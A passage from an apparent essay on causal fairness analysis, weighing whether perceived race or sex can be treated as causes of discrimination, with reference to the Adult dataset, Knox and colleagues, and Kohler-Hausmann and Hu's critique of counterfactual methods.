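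Neither reply justifies every method. Treating perceived race as the cause supports measures of direct discrimination, such as the gaps within cells of Q or the comparison of an applicant with similar people in the other group. It doesn't support the 17.5-point effect of sex through marital status in Adult, because an employer's perception of someone's sex doesn't determine whether that person is married. An analyst could still measure how an employer's use of marital status affects men and women, as in indirect discrimination law, without claiming that sex caused anyone's marital status. Replacing one person with another can cover more than a single perception, but only within the encounter. Knox and colleagues accept that this leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to minority neighbourhoods.

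If Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right, the counterparts constructed for individual applicants and the separate effects along each path lose their causal meaning. The rates in each cell still describe the records, and an analyst can still change a dataset to make them more equal. But to choose which attributes to hold fixed, the analyst would need a moral argument, which a graph could not provide, about what makes treatment of a group unfair.
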